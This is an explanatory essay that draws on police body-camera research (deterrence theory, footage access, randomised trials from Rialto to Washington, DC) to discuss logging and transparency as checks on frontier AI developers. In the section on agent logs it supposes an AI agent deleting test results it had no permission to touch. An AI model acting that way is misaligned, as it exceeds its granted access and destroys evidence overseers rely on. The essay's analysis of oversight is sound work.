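# Police body camera trials and transparency as a check on frontier AI developers

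## What police cameras record and what AI developers are asked to record

A body-worn camera is a small video and audio recorder worn on a police officer's uniform, facing outward. Most US police forces now use them. The main public argument for buying them was that officers would behave better if they knew they were being filmed, and that people could use the footage to prove misconduct if they didn't. Researchers have tested the first claim many times, with mixed results.

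A similar argument now applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some proposals would have these companies log what they do and open the logs to outsiders. Nobody appears to have tested such a proposal in an experiment, and no published work seems to draw the comparison with police cameras in full. Applying the camera evidence to AI companies therefore requires an inference, and its strength depends on practical details such as who starts the recording and who keeps it.

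### From standby to storage

For most of a shift the camera is in standby, which means it is on but saves nothing. The officer usually activates it, or starts it recording, by pressing a large button or bar. Some models activate automatically, for instance when the patrol car's emergency lights come on. Police Magazine's *Body-Worn Cams* (2016) described an early system that started the camera when an officer drew a sidearm. Manufacturers have promoted such triggers for a decade, but when Henry, Rojek and colleagues surveyed US police agencies in *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (2026), only eight of the 640 agencies with cameras (1.3%) said that theirs activated automatically.

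In nearly every department, officers have discretion over activation, which is the freedom of the person being recorded to decide when recording happens. Department policies limit this discretion on paper. *Body-Worn Cameras in Law Enforcement Agencies, 2016* (Hyland, 2018), which reports a federal survey, found that 86% of agencies with cameras had a policy or were drafting one. Most of those policies listed events that officers must record. Of the agencies with such a list, 93% included traffic stops and 84% included the use of firearms, so about one in six of these agencies did not require officers to film a shooting.

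Standby is not quite blank, though. The camera keeps filming in a short loop, writing over the same small stretch of memory, and on activation it attaches the latest loop to the front of the new file. The loop usually holds between 30 seconds and two minutes. An officer who presses the button just after a punch may still have the punch on video. About 85% of the agencies with cameras in the survey by Henry and colleagues have this buffer. It helps an officer who is late, but if the officer never presses the button, the loop overwrites itself and nothing survives. (At least one manufacturer, WatchGuard, sold a camera in 2016 that kept writing to memory all the time, so that a department could recover an event more than a day later.)

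After the shift, the officer puts the camera in a dock, which copies the files to the department's own server or to online storage. Axis, a manufacturer, advertises a dock that begins an encrypted transfer as soon as the camera is in place. Most departments also require officers to label each video by type of incident, generally by hand. Many departments use this label to decide how long to keep the video, according to the *FAQs* of the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the Justice Department office that funds many camera programmes. For a traffic stop that ends in a written warning, 58% of agencies keep the video for between a month and a year, and 3% delete it within a month.

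Hardly anyone watches most body camera footage. A department cannot review every video, so supervisors look at encounters that led to force or a complaint, and perhaps at a few others chosen at random. By 2025, only 3% of agencies had adopted software that scans footage.

A body camera points away from the officer, so it mainly shows the member of the public, and the officer may appear only as a voice and a pair of hands. Newell, who wrote the book *Police Visibility*, calls this collateral visibility. He studied two police agencies in Washington State. An anonymous person requested all of their footage under the public records law and put videos on YouTube. One showed police questioning a young woman they had detained in a prostitution sting. Nobody had complained about the officers involved, and the video made her far more visible than the officers.

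### Who holds the footage

The police agency normally owns the footage. The camera maker Axon's standard contract, the *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement*, gives the customer ownership and control of everything it uploads and makes the customer solely responsible for sharing and deleting it. Axon may open the files to fix faults or enforce the contract, and for little else. The Bureau of Justice Assistance points departments to similar guidance on keeping ownership of the data and forbidding the storage company to mine or share it. About 72% of agencies now rent outside cloud storage, but under terms like these they still decide what happens to the footage.

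Footage access means who may see a recording, when, and who decides. Hyland asked agencies who could open a video directly, without filing a formal request. The chief could in 88% of agencies, the officer who made the recording in 60%, and the district attorney's office, which prosecutes crimes, in 20%. Among local departments with 500 or more officers, 86% gave the recording officer direct access. Prosecutors without direct access can still request a video, but the department answers the request, usually under a written policy for sharing footage with prosecutors.

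ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, concluded in 2023 that this arrangement came about mostly by default. Politicians hurried to buy cameras without deciding who would control the footage, which left police departments to choose what to record, who could see it and when.

### Why American police bought cameras so quickly

Police in Britain and Canada were using body-worn cameras in the mid-2000s. According to Police Chief Magazine's *Body-Worn Cameras Then and Now* (2025), manufacturers could not interest American departments until a series of widely publicised police killings made cameras the obvious remedy. The federal judge Shira Scheindlin had already ordered New York City's police to try them in 2013, when she ruled that the department's practice of stopping and searching people on the street, known as stop-and-frisk, was unconstitutional. She expected the cameras to provide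 an objective record of each stop and improve behaviour on both sides, and she thought people with complaints would no longer feel that it was their word against an officer's.

In August 2014, an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown. The officer had no camera, and accounts of Brown's last moments conflicted. Brown's mother asked Missouri's legislators to make cameras standard equipment. In December, the Obama administration announced a $75 million plan to equip up to 50,000 officers over three years. *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* (Seacrest and Snider, 2025) also attributes the spread of cameras to competition among smartphone makers, which had made small sensors, batteries and memory cheap enough to put a camera on every patrol officer. Early reports of large drops in the use of force and complaints also encouraged adoption.

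US police agencies bought cameras much faster than researchers studied them. By 2016, 47% of agencies had acquired cameras, and by 2020 about 62% had. In a 2025 survey by Henry and colleagues, 92% of responding agencies had them, but only 28% of the agencies contacted replied, and those with cameras may have been more likely to reply. Adoption jumped in 2015 and 2016, and again between 2020 and 2022, after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd.

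New York City residents told New York University researchers that they wanted transparency, disclosure and filming from the start of every encounter. In a separate survey, officers worried that footage would "show a different side of the story than what would otherwise be told". ProPublica noted that this was exactly what Scheindlin and the people suing the department intended.

Police agencies give several reasons for using cameras, and surveys differ on which are most common. *Body-Worn Cameras A Decade Later* (Police Executive Research Forum, 2023) cites a 2015 survey in which nearly 92% of municipal agencies gave accountability, transparency and legitimacy as their primary reason. The federal survey a year later let agencies choose any number of reasons. The top answers were officer safety (82%), fewer or more easily resolved complaints (81%), better evidence (79%) and less legal liability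 (78%), with accountability just behind (74%). The two surveys don't really conflict, since a chief can want all of these. But only 34% of agencies, and 63% of the largest local departments, chose reducing use of force, meaning physical coercion by police, which researchers usually count from officers' own reports. Use of force is one of the outcomes that researchers have studied most, so a camera programme can fail to reduce it in a trial and still give many of the chiefs who bought the cameras most of what they wanted.

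At first, many officers feared that supervisors would use the footage to second-guess and discipline them, and some unions called the cameras an unreasonable change in working conditions. By most accounts, officers came to support the cameras after finding that video could clear them of false accusations. Police Chief Magazine describes research in which officers expected cameras to affect the use of force by officers in general, but not their own.

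### Two kinds of record at an AI developer

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are private companies, and much of what they do with a new model happens out of public sight. Staff may use it to write code or run experiments long before any customer can, and the company may decide never to sell it. Using a model inside the company that built it is called internal deployment.

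External visibility is what people outside a company can learn about its decisions and systems without relying on its goodwill. Even a detailed blog post about safety tests adds little to external visibility, because the company could have chosen not to publish it. A document that a regulator can demand adds more.

A log is a dated record of actions or decisions, made as they happen, so an account put together after things have gone wrong is not a log. People who discuss "logging" at AI companies can easily confuse two different kinds of record.

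One record is a log of what the company's AI agents do. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as running programs and editing files. Software can write this log automatically, noting for example that the agent opened a certain file at 14:02 and ran a certain command at 14:03. The other is a record of what the company's leaders and staff decide. It would show who approved giving the agent access to that file, what test results they had, and whether anybody objected.

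A chief executive might overrule a safety team that recommends another month of tests before a model goes into internal use, and even a complete agent log could contain no record of the decision. If an agent deletes test results that it had no permission to touch, the deletion might never appear in the minutes of that year's management meetings.

Police cameras resemble both the agent log and the decision record, which makes the two easier to confuse. A camera works more like the agent log, because it captures events directly and the person on film does not compose the record. But its purpose is to restrain people who hold power, and at an AI company those people are the subjects of the decision record. People mostly write that record themselves, as minutes, memos or approvals, so it is closer in form to an officer's written report than to footage. A company could close part of the gap with,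 for example, a release system that will not deploy a model until a named person signs and that stores the time of the signature, though such a system would not record informal conversations.

The same difference applies to activation, which for a company means the event that triggers a log entry. Every command an agent runs can trigger an entry, but logging decisions requires someone, usually a company employee, to define first what counts as a decision.

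The organisation being recorded usually holds both records, as it does with police footage. A developer keeps its logs on its own systems or on cloud servers it controls, and apart from what disclosure laws require, it chooses who sees them. If anything, the company's position is stronger than a police department's. Footage of a patrol officer shows a subordinate, and a chief who wants to discipline that officer can use it. When the record covers a chief executive's decisions, the board may be the only part of the company with the authority to act on it.

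### Reading a camera trial

Despite these differences, camera trials are worth consulting, mostly because there appear to be no published experiments on transparency at AI developers. *Research on body-worn cameras* (Lum, Stoltz and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 70 empirical studies of the cameras' effects on officers, citizens, investigations and police organisations. Only some studies of cameras are experiments (one of the best known took place in Washington, D.C.), but that is still an unusually large number of experiments for an attempt to restrain people in power by recording them.

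A randomised trial assigns people, shifts or places to a measure by chance, so that researchers can attribute later differences to the measure. In a hypothetical police force of 200 patrol officers, a lottery gives cameras to 100. Over the next year, the officers with cameras use force 40 times and those without use it 50 times. Because the groups were chosen by chance, calmer officers were no more likely to end up in one than the other, so the 20% gap is a fair estimate of the cameras' effect. If the force had asked for volunteers instead, the gap might have arisen because calmer officers were more likely to volunteer.

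Now suppose that 30 of the 100 officers assigned cameras never switch them on. Those 30 may well be the officers who use force most, so leaving them out of the count could make the cameras look more effective than they are. Researchers therefore usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between officers assigned a camera and officers not assigned one, whether or not anyone used the cameras. This measures the effect of handing out cameras, which can differ greatly from the effect of being filmed.

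The difference between 40 and 50 incidents could also be due to chance. A confidence interval is a range of possible true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers usually calculate it by a method that would include the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repeated trials. In this example, if each incident is independent of the others, the interval runs from about 47% less force to about 21% more, so the result doesn't prove whether cameras reduce force. With ten times as many incidents, 400 against 500, the estimate would still be 20% less force, but the interval would narrow to between roughly 9% and 30% less.

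Contamination occurs when the comparison group is exposed to the measure being tested. Officers without cameras often answer calls alongside colleagues who have them, and the cameras film both. If officers with cameras use force 40 times and those without use it 50 times, the measured reduction is 20%. If contamination lowers the second count to 44, the measured reduction falls to 9%, even though the cameras are preventing more force overall. A reader who sees only the totals could not tell this result apart from that of cameras with very little effect.

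## Theory: why being recorded might change conduct, and why it might not

A recording has no consequences for an officer until somebody watches it and acts on it. Deterrence theory holds that people avoid misconduct when they expect to be penalised for it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, put this in economic terms: a person commits an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. A camera can therefore deter misconduct by raising the expected penalty.

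### The expected cost of misconduct

For misconduct that a camera might catch, the expected cost is a product:

*expected cost = chance of being recorded × chance that someone reviews the recording × chance of a sanction given review × size of the sanction*

Suppose cameras record 90% of encounters, supervisors review 2% of the recordings, and 10% of the reviews that show misconduct lead to a sanction, which costs the officer $50,000 in lost pay. Each act of misconduct then has a 0.18% chance of being sanctioned (0.9 × 0.02 × 0.1), so its expected cost to the officer is $90. Reviewing 20% of recordings would raise that to $900. Recording every encounter while still reviewing 2% of the recordings would raise it only to $100.

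A sanction ten times as large seems to deter real people less than ten times as much review, though by the same arithmetic the two should deter equally. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, also treats the certainty of punishment as a product of several chances, but he sees no reason why equal changes in each should deter equally. He concludes from his review of the evidence that the chance of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of what follows. In Florida, for example, penalties jump when a young person turns 18, yet offending barely falls. One explanation is that people dread getting caught even apart from any formal penalty, because family and friends disapprove. A police officer might likewise dread a sergeant watching the video, even if no formal penalty followed. Nagin adds that certainty deters nobody unless something unpleasant follows.

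The chance that reviewed footage leads to a sanction also depends on who reviews it. Jones et al. (2017) gave people an officer's report of a violent encounter, the body camera footage, or both. Viewers' existing attitudes to the police predicted how they interpreted the footage. A police supervisor and a civilian board could therefore review the same footage and impose sanctions at quite different rates.

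The example also treats the chances as independent, but complaints trigger review. If a department reviews the video whenever someone complains, an officer who mistreats a person certain to complain faces an expected cost of $4,500, while an officer who mistreats someone who will never complain still faces $90. More random review would mostly protect people who are afraid to complain or don't expect anyone to believe them.

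An officer who is about to break the rules has a reason to leave the camera off, so encounters with misconduct are less likely to be recorded. If cameras record 90% of all encounters but only 30% of those with misconduct, recording everything would more than triple the expected penalty for misconduct. The increase would be only one-ninth if the gaps in recording were unrelated to misconduct.

### The camera as protection

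An officer can face a sanction without any video, sometimes without having done anything wrong. The incentive to behave well therefore depends on how much more likely a sanction is for officers who misbehave than for those who don't. Suppose that, without video, 6% of complaints against guilty officers and 2% of complaints against innocent ones end in a sanction, a gap of 4 percentage points. If video changes those figures to 10% and 0.5%, the gap grows to 9.5 points, partly because fewer complaints against innocent officers end in a sanction. So video can both protect officers and deter misconduct, at least when the footage is accurate and complete.

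Shefali Patil and Ethan Bernstein found that officers think of cameras as protection. According to UT Austin's *Police Attitudes about Body Cameras Suggest Workers May See Benefits*, officers worried less about losing autonomy when they could see their own footage. But protection could also make an officer less cautious. An outward-facing camera may show a suspect's resistance more clearly than the officer's own part in provoking it. An officer who can also choose when to record can accumulate mostly favorable videos.

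### Feeling watched

People may also behave better on camera without weighing the consequences. According to self-awareness theory, people who feel watched think more about how they look to others, and so follow social norms more closely. *Self-Awareness to Being Watched and Socially-Desirable Behavior* (2015), the report on a camera trial in Rialto, California, cites experiments in which mirrors, or just a picture of eyes, made people more likely to follow rules. It also cites a pooled analysis of 44 studies of fixed public cameras (CCTV), which found 16% less crime where there were cameras. Most of that reduction came from car parks, and the cameras had little effect on violence. The Rialto researchers expected a camera on an officer's chest to work better because it is much harder to ignore.

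Constant recording ensures that misconduct is recorded, but an officer may still think it unlikely that anybody will watch the footage. One paper on a body camera trial therefore goes too far when it describes the trial as setting the certainty of apprehension for misconduct at 100%.

Self-awareness should affect conduct even if nobody reviews the footage, as long as the officer notices the camera. Habituation could weaken this effect, since an officer may be very conscious of the camera in the first week and hardly think about it by the hundredth shift. Deterrence could also fade if the officer learns that nobody watches the footage. More review should keep deterrence from fading but might do little about habituation. In either case, a short trial could find an effect that later disappears.

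The trade publication Police1 describes an experiment in one city that used yellow stickers to make body cameras more obvious. The stickers did not reduce force and may have increased it. However, some officers in the comparison group may have announced their cameras aloud, which would make the stickers' effect harder to measure.

Too much self-awareness may be harmful. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Paradoxical Effects of Self-Awareness of Being Observed*, compared assaults on officers in shifts with and without cameras in ten trials. Assaults averaged about 39 per 1,000 arrests with cameras and 28 without. The researchers suggest that officers who were busy monitoring themselves reacted less well to danger. Officers with cameras may also have been more willing to report assaults because they had video as evidence.

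The member of the public may also feel watched and calm down. This requires the camera to be on and the person to know about it, be able to respond, and be agitated to begin with. In *Is There a Civilizing Effect on Citizens?*, Patterson reports that observers in Tempe, Arizona, saw all of these conditions in two of 166 encounters (1.2%). An effect confined to 1% of encounters could still matter if those were the ones heading for violence, because force is also rare. Before its trial, Rialto recorded about 1.5 uses of force per 1,000 contacts.

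### What an extra signal is worth

Economists study monitoring as a problem between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The principal can't see the agent's effort, only the result, which depends partly on luck. In *Moral Hazard and Observability*, Holmström (1979) asked when another signal about the agent's effort would let the two write a better contract.

Call the result *x*, the signal *y* and the effort *a*. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two parts:

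*f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)*

A signal that costs nothing to collect and use is valuable, however noisy it is, unless someone who already knows the result would learn nothing more about effort from it.

Holmström's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can also fail because of a part he has no control over. If the owner can find out which part broke, she can pay him more when the failure wasn't his fault, and get the same effort from him while making his pay depend less on luck. Body camera footage could give similar information to a police chief who otherwise has only a count of complaints, some of them unfounded.

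Watching footage costs money, but Holmström noted that a principal can spend less by looking at the signal only after a bad result or by checking at random, much as police departments do, and that both methods still provide useful information. He also showed that even a tiny chance of checking is enough if the signal reveals the agent's action exactly and the principal can impose very heavy penalties. Nagin's evidence on severity gives reason to doubt that this would work on real people.

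Later work limits the result in other ways. In *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, Dye and Sridharan (2005) studied agents who must both work hard and report honestly when a project is ready. They found that whether a signal belongs in the contract also depends on how severe the control problem is.

A more practical limit arises in jobs with several tasks. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains that strong rewards for a task that is easy to measure draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. At the bank Wells Fargo, managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. A camera records how an officer treats someone during a stop, but it has nothing to record when the officer decides to stay in the car. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *The deterrence spectrum*, call the extreme case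 over-deterrence, in which officers withdraw from encounters altogether.

### When seeing the action makes the agent conform

In Holmström's model, the principal can base the agent's reward on anything they both observe. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) considered agents who care about their reputations and whose pay can't depend on what the principal sees. He distinguished between observing the agent's actions and observing their consequences.

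His example can be told as a story about a fund manager who must put a client's money into either a technology stock or a bank stock. Each is equally likely to do better. Half of all managers are skilled, but no manager knows whether they are. A skilled manager always gets the right hint when the technology stock is going to win, but gets a hint no better than a coin toss when the bank stock is. An unskilled manager's hint is always a coin toss. A manager who follows the hint will be right 5/8 of the time. The manager wants only to look skilled.

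Suppose the client sees which stock the manager chose, and believes that managers follow their hints. After the result, the client puts the chance that the manager is skilled at:

| Manager's choice | Technology stock wins | Bank stock wins |
|---|---|---|
| Technology stock | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Bank stock | 0 | 1/2 |

Choosing the technology stock never makes a manager look worse than choosing the bank stock, and sometimes makes them look much better. If the client believes managers follow their hints, a manager whose hint favours the bank stock can expect a reputation of 5/9 by ignoring it and only 1/3 by following it. Managers therefore don't follow their hints, and the client's belief can't last. If managers don't randomise, the only stable outcome is that they all choose the same stock whatever their hint. They are then right half the time, and the client learns nothing about who is skilled.

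Now suppose the client sees only whether the investment succeeded. Success raises the client's estimate of the chance that the manager is skilled to 3/5, and failure lowers it to 1/3. (Prat's manuscript has 2/5 for failure, but Bayes' rule gives 1/3, and the argument is unaffected.) The manager looks more skilled if the investment succeeds, and so follows the hint.

Principals can still benefit from seeing actions. The problem arises when one choice looks much cleverer than the other. If skilled managers also got the right hint at least three-quarters of the time when the bank stock was going to win, managers would follow their hints even when the client could see their choices, and the client would learn more by watching.

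Prat also found that revealing an agent's action is safer when the principal is more likely to see its consequences, because an agent who ignores good evidence in order to conform will probably be seen to fail. This suggests publishing decisions after their results are known. Sweden, he notes, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government implements it. As evidence for the model, he cites US pension funds, which did worse than mutual funds even though pension fund investors questioned managers about their strategy. This is weak evidence, because the two kinds of fund differ in other ways. Economists have since tested the idea more directly with central bank transcripts.

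Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, showed that seeing consequences can also make things worse when some mistakes do much more harm than others. For example, an AI company's safety manager might see a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw. A manager judged on how often they are right will approve the model, since they will be right 70% of the time. But if missing a flaw does fifty times as much harm as a needless delay, the manager should hold it back.

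Police misconduct is mostly closer to Holmström's problem than to Prat's, because the rules usually specify how an officer should behave and the public wants officers to follow them. Deciding whether to deploy an AI model takes more judgement. An executive whose every memo goes straight to outsiders might disregard private doubts and choose whatever looks responsible to those outsiders. But an executive who hides a known danger presents Holmström's problem, and secrecy would only help that executive.

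### Predictions about activation, access and sanctions

If officers tend to leave cameras off before misconduct, removing their discretion over activation should have a large effect, even in a department that already records most encounters. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) argue along these lines in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*. In ten trials, they found that force fell where officers had no such discretion and rose where officers used it only during camera shifts. The timing of activation should matter too. The buffer, which saves the moments before activation, can still deter an officer who switches the camera on halfway through a struggle. Self-awareness can't change what the officer has already done, so it requires the officer to start recording early. For a company, the equivalent is a log entry that software creates before anyone knows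 whether the decision will look bad.

Wider access to footage should deter misconduct if it adds reviewers who actually watch it and don't answer to the person recorded. In Prat's model, it is better to open the record of decisions that call for judgement after their consequences are visible. This delay need not weaken deterrence much, as long as nobody can alter the record in the meantime and sanctions are still possible when it opens.

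The theories disagree most clearly about recording without sanctions. Under the deterrence formula, a camera has no effect if reviewers never act, while self-awareness theory predicts some improvement, at least until the officer gets used to the camera. Heavy sanctions should reduce misconduct on video, but they also give people a reason to avoid activities that are recorded. With heavy sanctions, a police force could see fewer uses of force simply because its officers make fewer stops, and an AI developer could see fewer objections in its meeting minutes because staff raise them by phone instead.

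## Randomised trials of police cameras

### Rialto, California

The first randomised trial of police body cameras began in February 2012 in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people. All 54 of the city's frontline officers took part. Splitting so few officers into two groups would have allowed the trial to detect only a very large effect, so the researchers randomised shifts instead. Over a year, they assigned 489 twelve-hour shifts to use cameras and 499 to go without. On camera shifts, officers had to film every encounter with the public, except for a few sensitive kinds such as meetings with informants, and had to tell people they were being filmed.

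Over a year, officers used force 17 times on shifts without cameras and 8 times on shifts with them, a difference of nine incidents. In the main analysis, the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% less force on camera shifts to 10% more. Because that range includes zero difference, the result narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance. A second calculation, based on the number of contacts with the public, did find a significant difference.

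Rialto is also often cited for a fall in complaints, as Grossmith, Owens and colleagues (2015) noted in their report on a later London trial. The public made 24 complaints against Rialto's officers in the year before the trial and 3 during it, a drop of 88%. But two of those three came from shifts with cameras and one from a shift without. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, therefore lists no significant difference in complaints between the two kinds of shift.

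The choice of comparison matters because the trial randomly assigned cameras to shifts, not to years. Other changes in Rialto between 2011 and 2012 could have reduced complaints, such as closer attention from managers or a different way of receiving complaints at the front desk. Complaints had also varied widely before the cameras were introduced, from 36 to 51 to 24 in successive years.

The researchers' other explanation was that the same officers worked both kinds of shift and may have carried better habits from camera shifts into the rest of their work. Comparing the shifts would then understate the cameras' effect. The figures for force fit this explanation. At the rate on shifts without cameras, officers would have used force about 34 times in a full year, compared with more than 60 times in the year before the trial. But a city-wide change unrelated to cameras would produce the same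 pattern, and the researchers had no second city to compare with Rialto.

The University of Cambridge's *Body-worn video* later reported a similar headline result from a much larger set of trials, a 93% reduction in complaints. *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2017), a working paper by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock on their own trial, points out that in these trials, as in Rialto, the significant results came from comparing complaints before and after the cameras arrived, while the groups with and without cameras did not detectably differ.

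### Orlando, London, Las Vegas and Milwaukee

Other researchers assigned cameras to officers or teams, so that no officer worked in both groups. *Evaluating the Impact of Police Officer Body-Worn Cameras (BWCs)* (Jennings, Lynch and Fridell, 2015) reports a year-long trial in Orlando, Florida, that compared 46 officers randomly chosen to wear cameras with 43 who had none. Significantly fewer of the officers with cameras used force, and they received fewer complaints from the public.

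*USF Study Indicates Body Cameras Work* (2015), from the public radio station WUSF, reported that force fell by 53% and complaints by 65% among Orlando officers with cameras. Like the 88% in Rialto, these figures compare officers with their own previous year. Force also fell among the Orlando officers without cameras, so part of the 53% would probably have happened anyway. The comparison between the two groups still favours cameras, and contamination was probably slight, since officers told interviewers that they rarely met a colleague wearing a camera. But with 46 officers, a few who often use force can change the result a good deal.

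Jennings told WUSF that officers reported a change in their own behaviour, but in the end-of-trial survey only about one in four agreed that the camera had affected how they acted. Between 30% and 40% thought it had affected citizens or other officers.

The London trial was much bigger. Grossmith and colleagues worked with emergency response teams in ten boroughs between May 2014 and April 2015. In each borough, they randomly chose two teams to wear cameras and three to go without. After they dropped two teams because of a mistake in one borough, they had 814 officers with cameras and 1,246 without. The police gave each officer in the camera teams a personal camera, training and guidance on when to use it. The main outcomes were complaints, stop and search, and what happened to violent crime cases, and did not include use of force.

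Officers in camera teams faced fewer allegations, especially of oppressive behaviour, which includes assault and harassment. One complaint can contain several allegations, such as unlawful arrest and rudeness. These officers also received fewer complaints in total, but the difference was not statistically significant. The whole trial had only 261 complaints, too few to measure a modest effect well.

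Cameras had no overall effect on the number or type of searches, although the researchers had expected that officers with cameras would want to be surer of their grounds and so would search fewer people. Officers with cameras were also less likely than those without to say that they needed stronger justification for their actions. Some told interviewers that footage could back up their reasons for a search. This fits the idea that cameras protect officers, who have little reason to search less if they expect the video to support them.

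In Las Vegas, the criminologist Anthony Braga and colleagues ran a trial with more than 400 officers. Officers with cameras received fewer complaints and filed fewer use-of-force reports than those without. They also made more arrests and issued more citations, so doing less police work can't explain why they used less force. Of the trials that assigned cameras to individual American officers, this one gives the best evidence that cameras help.

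In a 2016 trial in Milwaukee, researchers assigned cameras to 252 officers and compared them with 252 others. According to CrimeSolutions, the cameras had no significant effect on use of force, complaints or arrests over nine months. The department's current policy lists 12 kinds of event that officers must record, including vehicle stops, searches and pursuits, and lets them switch their cameras off for sensitive interviews, such as those with victims of sexual assault.

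That result is weaker evidence about complaints than it seems. In the nine months before the trial, there was about one complaint for every ten officers, or between 20 and 30 in each group. At that rate, if cameras prevented a fifth of complaints, the groups would differ by about five, too few to distinguish from chance.

Cameras seemed to change how Milwaukee's officers spent their time. Officers wearing them stopped fewer people on their own initiative and spent more time patrolling neighbourhoods on foot, while their total self-initiated work stayed about the same. This could be mild over-deterrence, since a street stop is more likely to lead to a complaint than a foot patrol is. It could equally mean that officers gave up stops they couldn't have justified, since the counts don't separate those from justified ones.

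### Ten trials with one design

The criminologists behind the Rialto trial then led an attempt to repeat it elsewhere. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel and colleagues, 2016) combined ten trials in several countries, covering 2.2 million hours of officers' work. As in Rialto, the researchers randomly chose which shifts had cameras.

Police forces count use of force differently, so the researchers combined their results using a standardised difference, *d*. This is the gap between the camera and control averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome varies. A positive *d* means more force with cameras. The average *d* for use of force was 0.021, with a confidence interval from −0.089 to 0.130, so cameras made no detectable difference on average.

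The ten trials probably don't rule out a benefit that a police chief would care about, although the interval looks very narrow given that researchers usually call a *d* of 0.2 small. Most shifts involve no force, and when an event is that rare, a small *d* can represent a large proportional change. In Rialto, halving the use of force amounted to a *d* of only 0.14. On that scale, a *d* of −0.089 would be a cut of about a third. This is only a rough guide, because other police forces have different rates.

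Assaults on officers rose (*d* = 0.176, confidence interval 0.061 to 0.290). Ariel and colleagues later suggested that self-awareness was a cause, though more complete reporting of assaults could also explain the increase.

The change in force also varied a lot around the average, with force rising at some sites and falling at others. The researchers later linked this difference to whether officers chose when to record.

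Trials elsewhere have been just as hard to summarise. In Phoenix, complaints fell significantly but recorded force rose, according to CrimeSolutions. In New York City, CrimeSolutions found no significant difference in arrests or in arrests involving force. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras* rates an Australian programme as having negative effects on both force and complaints. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) reviewed the evidence in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* and concluded that cameras can reduce complaints, but that this might reflect a change in what people report rather than in how officers treat them.

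### Washington, DC

The trial in Washington lowered expectations of cameras more than any other. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, worked with the city's Metropolitan Police Department to assign cameras to 1,189 officers and none to another 1,035. With 2,224 officers in total, the trial was the largest randomised evaluation of cameras at the time.

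In most districts, the researchers paired officers who were similar in characteristics such as sex, race, length of service and past use of force. They then gave a camera to one officer in each pair at random, so that the two groups would start out nearly alike. The department issued cameras district by district between June 2015 and May 2016, and the researchers studied the first 212 days in each. The trial could not run much longer because a city law required every officer to have a camera by the end of 2016.

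A strict rule required officers to start recording as soon as a dispatcher sent them to a call, or at the beginning of any activity they started themselves. A list of 23 kinds of event covered nearly everything else, including stops, searches, arrests and uses of force. If officers followed the rule, the camera was running before an encounter could turn violent, early enough for self-awareness to affect behaviour.

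Officers with cameras each uploaded about 665 videos a year, and those without uploaded 14, presumably because a few got hold of cameras anyway. The 814 London officers made about 59 recordings each during their trial, although many had cameras for only part of the year.

The researchers published their analysis plan before seeing any results, so that they could not try many analyses and report the one they liked best. Two teams of statisticians then ran the analysis separately. The main analysis covered the 1,922 officers in the seven ordinary police districts and left out special units.

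The best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if the researchers could repeat the trial many times. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

*74 ± 1.96 × 87 = −97 to +244*

The result is therefore consistent with anything from 97 fewer uses of force to 244 more. For comparison, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock's *Supplementary Materials* (2019) gives a baseline, without cameras, of 807 uses of force per 1,000 officers a year. The table shows the same calculation for four of their outcomes.

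| Outcome, per 1,000 officers a year | Without cameras | Estimated effect of cameras | 95% interval | Interval as a share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All force | 807 | +74 | −97 to +244 | −12% to +30% |
| Serious force | 36 | +14 | −14 to +41 | −38% to +114% |
| Force at night | 475 | −33 | −161 to +95 | −34% to +20% |
| Complaints | 280 | +57 | −24 to +138 | −9% to +49% |

The first row rules out, by the usual standard, any reduction in recorded force of more than about 12%. The baseline is an estimate, but allowing for that moves the limit only to about 11%. A halving of force, as in Rialto, is far outside the interval, but a 10% cut is within it and would still mean about 80 fewer uses of force per 1,000 officers each year.

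Yokum and colleagues also ran an analysis that adjusted for each officer's district, background and past use of force. The estimate was 133 more uses of force, with a standard error of 84, which is consistent with a reduction of at most about 4%.

Serious force, which includes shootings, baton blows, neck restraints and injuries that need hospital treatment, accounts for less than 5% of force incidents. The interval for the effect of cameras on serious force is so wide that they could have prevented more than a third of these incidents or doubled them. People who bought cameras because of police killings were mostly worried about this kind of force, but even the largest trial had too few cases to measure the effect well.

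The estimated effect on complaints was an increase of 57 per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 41. The confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than about 9%. This result is harder to reconcile with the other trials than the result for force, because a drop in complaints is the benefit that researchers elsewhere found most often.

These limits are for the intention-to-treat effect in a department where about half the officers on patrol had a camera. With contamination, the effect of equipping everyone could be larger than the interval suggests.

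### Why Washington's cameras made no measurable difference

Yokum and colleagues start with the simplest explanation, that the cameras really had no effect on behaviour. Officers and citizens may not have noticed them, or may have got used to them. In the working paper, they add that people may notice the camera and still act on fear or anger. The researchers looked for an early benefit that wore off and found none. The two groups behaved alike before and after the cameras arrived. This is some evidence against the idea that people got used to the cameras, since that should have produced at least a brief improvement at the start.

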